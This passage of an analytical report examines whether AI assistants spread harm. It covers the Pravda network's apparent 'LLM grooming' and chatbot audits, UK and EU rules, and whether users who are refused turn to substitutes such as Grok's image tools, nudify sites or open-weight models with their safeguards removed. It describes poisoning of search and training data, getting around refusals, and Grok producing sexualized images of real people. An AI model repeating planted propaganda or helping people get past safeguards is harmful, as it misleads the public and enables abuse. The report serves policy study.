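Fewer clicks can reduce harm that depends on people visiting a site, but not harm that comes from reading the answer itself. A pirate site or a deepfake library needs visitors, so an answer that describes the site without sending anyone there does little damage. A false medical claim in the answer can mislead people who never open a source. Likewise, if one reader in a hundred opens a source, linking to a fact-check will not help much unless the answer itself says that the claim is false.

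### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that look like local news outlets and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It had about 150 sites in early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder cites traffic estimates of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, therefore suspected that the network was aimed at chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Publishing the same claims on many sites could get them into training data or into the search results that assistants use.

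In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. Many people took this as proof that the grooming had worked.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputed that conclusion. On 22 April 2025 its researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok in Manchester and Bern, giving each chatbot 13 prompts four times in each city. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited one to support a false claim.

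All 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure stories. The researchers attribute them to *data voids*, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered, so a search turns up little except propaganda. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get around safeguards, and for treating answers that flagged a claim as false the same as answers that repeated it.

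The gap between 33% and 5% has several possible explanations. The *Misinformation Review* study included widely debunked claims, which chatbots handle easily, and tested only four products. The companies may also have acted on NewsGuard's report in the weeks between the two tests. Finally, the study's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so choosing a few different obscure stories could have changed the 5% considerably.

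Their evidence for data voids is good, but it does not count strongly against grooming. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to many kinds of questions. But a flood of propaganda should have the most effect where there is little else to find, and that is the pattern they observed. A data void does no harm until someone fills it, and *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) counts 6.3 million articles from the Pravda network in 2025. Lawfare also argues that some failures come from false stories spreading through fringe outlets and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots.

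The explanation affects which remedy will work. Demotion does little in a data void, because a search engine has no better page to put above the propaganda. Delisting the network would help whether or not anyone had groomed the chatbots, but the same story could reappear at a new address. Reliable coverage would last longer, though news organizations cannot debunk every invented story. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model trained without data from the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. This limits what the model can repeat from memory, but an assistant built on it could still find the sites through a search.

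Even criticism of the Pravda network may help its sites rank higher. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics told NewsGuard that search engines may treat links from articles exposing the sites as a sign of importance.

Later tests have not settled the dispute. UTS (2025) reports that in an informal check in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's claims and linked to fact-checkers. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude on ten recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods. It asked about each one neutrally, as someone who believed it, and as a propagandist wanting help. Claude repeated the falsehood in 3 of the 20 answers to the first two kinds of question, citing Pravda sites or the state broadcaster RT.

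Marchl and colleagues call this a sharp increase, because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of similar answers in earlier audits. But 4% of 20 answers is about one, so the increase is roughly two answers, and the false claims differed each time.

In the latest and largest of these tests, researchers at Demos, a British think tank, asked five AI models in English, French and German about 50 claims from another Russian outlet. The outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, is a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. One of its claims was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without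 telling the reader about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. These are fair objections to applying the 16.6% figure to today's public chatbots. All of these tests also used questions chosen to find failures, so they show that planted claims can appear in assistants' answers, but not how often ordinary users receive them. Measuring that would require the companies' own records of what people ask.

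### What people cannot see is missing

Companies could respond to these failures by excluding more sources, but some exclusions will be mistakes. A persistent reader can still scroll down to a page that Google wrongly demotes, and the page's owner can look up its position. But if an assistant wrongly leaves the page out, the answer still reads as though it were complete.

Outsiders cannot easily find out which sources an assistant considered and rejected. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) looked for a record of this in four products. Google's AI Overviews provided only the list of cited sources. ChatGPT provided a second list, but it included only 5 of the 604 web addresses ChatGPT had cited, so it could not have been the full pool ChatGPT chose from.

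This loss is smaller in practice than in principle, because few people look far down a list. Grossman and colleagues cite research in which more than 97% of clicks went to the first page of results, so almost no one saw a source on page four anyway. Losing the variety of results on the first page may matter more.

Kirsten and colleagues tested this with questions that a source could answer with "yes", "no" or something in between. Google's top ten results all agreed on only 16% of the questions, while AI systems gave a clear yes or no 74% of the time. Many of those answers may have been right, since a list can include bad pages that disagree with good ones. But when the researchers repeated a question five minutes later, the AI systems changed their position in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the system and its settings. An AI Overview first said that the Spanish province of Soria does not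 border Navarre, then that it does. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

Some sites may also lose visibility without anyone intending it. Many websites block the software that Google uses to collect training data for its Gemini models. This block does not apply to AI Overviews, yet Liu found that when sites ranked in the top ten results for a search that produced an overview, those with the block appeared in the overview 40% of the time, compared with 47% for sites that blocked no AI crawlers. Grossman and colleagues found a similar difference. The block may not be the cause, because the sites that use it differ in other ways. But according to research cited by Liu, reputable news outlets block AI crawlers several times as often as misinformation sites do. If blocking does reduce citations, it gives less reliable sites an advantage.

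An assistant can also state a false claim and correct it in the same sentence, which demotion cannot do. A results page shows the claim and the correction as separate links, and a reader may open only one. In the *Misinformation Review* study, 30 chatbot answers cited a Pravda site without supporting the falsehood. About two thirds of them warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The rest presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make an invented story seem respectable.

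Whether an assistant should correct a claim or leave it out should depend on the question. Someone who asks about a particular rumor has already heard it, and may turn to a worse source if the assistant doesn't address it. But if someone asks a general question about Ukraine, even a careful correction could introduce them to a rumor they had never heard. The audits did not test which approach leaves fewer people believing the claim. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a correction and others an answer that omits the claim, then asking both groups a week later whether they believe it.

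### British and European rules

Britain has acted mainly to protect websites from Google. Until 2026 a site could stay out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or giving up the text under its links there, and either step would have lost it visitors. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI features without a penalty in ordinary search. Southern (2026) explains in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* that the order also requires clearer attribution.

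Google opened the new setting to websites worldwide on 31 August. The marketing firm Zyppy tried it on its own site and reported that the site's appearances in Google's AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour. The site continued to rank in ordinary results.

Very few others seem to have followed. Liu examined 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers, and so should be among the most likely to leave, and found that more than 99.5% were still being cited after the first week. There was no sign of a later mass departure by mid-November. This eases the worry about data voids, because a mass withdrawal by reliable publishers would have left assistants with worse material. It also suggests that most publishers would rather appear in an answer that sends them few visitors than leave the place to a competitor.

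A second CMA order, on 17 June, requires Google to use "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" for ranking and to tell businesses more about how its rankings work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UK Introduces New Rules to Ensure Fairness in Google Search* (2026). *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google must also give notice before significant changes and that the rules include AI Overviews. Google can presumably still demote harmful sites if it does so consistently, but advance notice could help their operators adapt.

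The European Union has addressed harm to the public more directly. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections or mental health, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In a separate competition case, the Commission is investigating whether Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews without letting them refuse.

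The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine may not cover everything that ChatGPT writes. It applies to the part that retrieves information, not "the part that talks" (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). A false claim that ChatGPT finds on a website would fall under the new duties, but the same claim might not if the model produced it without searching. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

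The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request data from designated services. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether AI Overviews harm news sites. Once the duties apply to OpenAI, researchers could request records of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved but did not use, if the company keeps them. They could then check whether the sources it leaves out are mostly harmful.

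## When an AI system refuses: do users go to another one?

An AI assistant can leave a harmful source out of its answer or refuse to answer at all. After a refusal, the user can give up or try another tool. These users often want something that doesn't exist yet, such as a scam email or a fake nude of a coworker, so any other model that will make it can replace the first.

### Four responses to a harmful request

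Suppose someone asks an assistant how to make a poisonous gas from household products. The assistant could respond in four ways:

- A *refusal* gives the user nothing they asked for.
- A *partial safe answer* explains how to store cleaning products and what to do after breathing fumes, but leaves out how to make the gas.
- *Redirection to help* offers a crisis line, for example if the user seems suicidal.
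- A model with *missing knowledge* cannot give a correct recipe even if it tries, because its developer left the relevant material out of its training. It may invent a wrong one.

These responses should lead to different amounts of displacement. A worried parent who gets a partial safe answer has little reason to look elsewhere, but a plain refusal may send the same parent to a search engine. Neither response gives someone who means to poison a neighbor what they want. Redirection could reduce demand itself, although users clicked on the warnings about child abuse material only about once for every hundred times they appeared.

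### The substitute argument

The main argument against refusing is that it achieves nothing if users can get equally good help elsewhere. If another model writes the same scam email a minute later, *m* and *k* in the accounting rule are both about 1 and the victims are no better off. The refusal also inconveniences people with good reasons for asking, such as security researchers.

The conclusion that refusals simply move harm elsewhere holds only if the substitute is as good and as easy to use, and if nearly everyone wants the output enough to switch. The argument also fails if every company relies on it, because each company's assistant gives users an easy way around the others' refusals. British courts achieved little by blocking The Pirate Bay alone and more by blocking dozens of sites together.

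A user whose request is refused can reword it, try another company's assistant, search the web or use a dedicated service, such as an "undresser" (or "nudify") site. They can also run an *open-weight* model on their own computer. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and alter the model.

A company can see in its own logs when users reword a refused request. It could also randomly give some users a plain refusal and others a partial safe answer, and compare how often each group tries again. Detecting moves to other products would require a panel that tracks the same people across products, like the one that followed Parler's users. Public counts of VPN searches, downloads of altered models and visits to nudify sites are cruder, because they don't show whether any of these people had first been refused by an AI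 system.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

Some early evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked the whole of ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used synthetic controls built from other EU countries to measure how people in Italy tried to get around the block.

On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected from the control, on an index from 0 to 100. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The number of people using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to detect, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

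The searches may have faded because people had found a VPN or because they had given up. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level after it ended, but it could not show whether any particular person used a VPN.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. The researchers think programmers lost time finding ways around the block.

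Given the standard error, that fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%, and broader measures of the programmers' activity did not clearly change. The recovery does not prove that they got back into ChatGPT, because they could have worked without it or used another tool. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub's own AI coding assistant, Copilot, remained available.

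Italy's ban on ChatGPT shows that some people will try to regain access to a useful tool within days. It is weaker evidence of what users do after a refusal, because most Italian users probably wanted ChatGPT for lawful tasks and had little to fear from using a VPN. A VPN can also get around a national block but not a refusal, since ChatGPT would refuse much the same requests from a user in France.

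### Grok's image limits in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers public requests on X. In December 2025 many users began asking it to undress women in photographs the women had posted. Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it announced further limits to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

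AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok made on X between 25 December and 1 January, and 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. Most of the fall therefore came before X announced its main restriction, although X may have put it in place before announcing it.

The payment rule probably reduced the number of images too. Verified users made only 22% of them before 9 January but nearly all afterwards. If verified users had kept requesting images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%, but AI Forensics does not report totals.

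Requests also fell. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and online abuse, counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and 1 April. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January. About 33,000 followed in February and 15,000 in March. Requests may have fallen because Grok refused them, or because interest in the trend faded. In early January, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* predicted that the requests would "probably peter out" as the trend faded and removal requests caught up.

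Grok appeared to ISD to have stopped complying, but a larger study found that it was still making sexualized images of real people. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They used a model to flag sexualized images of real people, and a person then checked every flagged case. Of the 50,041 conversations they could analyze in which Grok made an image, 1,526, or about 3%, contained a sexualized image that a user had requested. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

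The 53% and 3% shares can't be compared, because "minimal attire" is a much broader category and includes pictures that nobody asked Grok to sexualize. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so their study shows that the abuse continued but not how much it declined.

The 1,526 remaining requests came from 839 users. The 170 who made more than one request accounted for 56% of the total, and nine of them accounted for 20%. This fits the idea that casual users dropped out and committed ones stayed, but requests might have been just as concentrated in December.

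### Whether Grok's users went to nudify sites

When a restriction covers only one of a company's products, users can very easily move to another. Users whom Grok refused on X could turn to Grok's separate website and app, which AI Forensics reported could produce images and videos far more explicit than anything Grok made on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still there.

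Other companies also offered substitutes. ISD found 181 websites with tools that could make sexual images from an uploaded photograph. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December to March, but this average covers weeks both before and after Grok's restrictions, so it cannot show whether the sites gained users.

Older traffic figures are a weak baseline because they cover a different list of sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. ISD's ten most popular sites had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. That is about five times as many, but ISD included face-swap and general image-editing tools, which many people use for other purposes. Monthly traffic to a fixed list of sites would be a much better test, and companies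 that estimate web traffic could provide it.

Nudify sites may also be an imperfect substitute for Grok. Cost is a small obstacle, since the sites typically offer a few free pictures and then charge as little as $1 each. But Grok posted its pictures in public, often beneath the woman's own photograph, whereas someone who uses a nudify site has to share the picture separately. ISD found that public humiliation was a common motive. For people with that motive, *k* may be below 1 after a move, because some will not take the extra step of sharing the picture. A picture that stays private can still do harm, but it would not appear in a study of public posts.

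Some users preferred privacy anyway. Indicator quotes one who complained that public requests would "destroy grok fakes" and said people should make them in private groups. Neither ISD nor Fontana and colleagues followed individuals from Grok to another tool, so *m* remains unknown.

### Open-weight models with safeguards removed

People who want text can also use altered open-weight models, since anyone can change such a model so that it seldom refuses and then share it. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories of these altered models on Hugging Face in September 2025. They had 43.1 million recorded downloads, slightly more than a single popular unaltered model had. Sokhansanj gave 20 of the altered models 50 unsafe requests, and on average they complied with 80%, compared with 19% for unaltered models.

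Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use these models, because one person can download many models, or the same one repeatedly. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes models that people wanted for writing fiction. The compliance figure includes partial compliance and does not measure whether the answers would work.

The supply of altered models has continued to grow. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Because the copies sit in separate accounts, they can outlast the originals,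 as copies of Civitai's deleted models did.

This growth does not show that refusals drove people to altered models. Sokhansanj found that new versions tended to appear after major releases of open-weight models, which suggests that hobbyists were adapting whatever had just come out. If refusals were the main cause, downloads should jump when a popular assistant tightens its rules. Hugging Face publishes download totals only for the past month and for all time, so a researcher would have to record them regularly to check this.

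Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of models. 10a Labs found that developers published about 30 apps a month built on altered models in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began as the models became easier to install, several months before the largest rise in the number of models. This supports the reply that small obstacles deter many people, but the reply gets weaker as the obstacles disappear. Of the 1,643 apps, 25% were explicitly malicious, and the others could have had lawful uses.

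WYSU describes one case that looks like direct displacement. A cybercrime forum member who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another recommended software for altering models. A single case cannot show how common this is. People run altered models on their own computers, so the developers cannot see what users ask.

Switching to an altered model could also make *k* greater than 1. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, an American counterterrorism research center, described altered models that responded to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement. Hunter worries most about isolated people whom a chatbot might encourage further. By switching, such a person would also lose any chance of the original assistant pointing them to help.

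### Leaving material out of training

Altering a model can stop it from refusing, but cannot by itself supply facts the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that filtering a model's training data builds in safeguards that resist tampering. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also says that filtering can prevent misuse more robustly, although it calls protections for open-weight models immature overall.

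Someone can get around filtering by training the model further on the missing material or giving it a document to read. A model that can search the web may also find the information there. Filtering should work best for specialized facts that appear in few places, such as details of making a biological weapon, and less well for abilities that a model can build from ordinary knowledge.

Hacking is partly an ability of this kind, since it relies heavily on programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

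Moonshot's filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Even so, the release gave hackers a much better open-weight model than they had before, which made other companies' refusals easier to get around.

### How good the substitute is and who is asking

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. How much that gap protects people depends on the task. A year-old model can already write a convincing scam email, so a better model's refusal may make little difference. The gap matters more for finding new software flaws, because companies with the best models may be able to fix a flaw before attackers with weaker models find it.

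The other reply to the substitute argument is that many people who make harmful requests are casual and will not bother to switch. This is plausible, but the share who give up can be very different from the share of harm prevented. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a scam, and 50 practiced criminals among them would cause 80% of the harm. After a refusal, all 50 switch to another model, as do 5% of the others, and the weaker model makes each of them three quarters as harmful. Then

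harm left = (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) × 0.75 ≈ 0.61

More than 90% of the people gave up, but harm fell by only 39%. If the substitute had been just as good, harm would have fallen by 19%.

Refusals probably prevent more harm when casual users cause much of it. For example, a bored user with no technical skill can humiliate a stranger with a single request for a fake nude. With biological weapons, one determined person could be more dangerous than thousands of curious ones. That person has the strongest reason to look for another model, so a refusal helps only if the other models they can reach are less capable.
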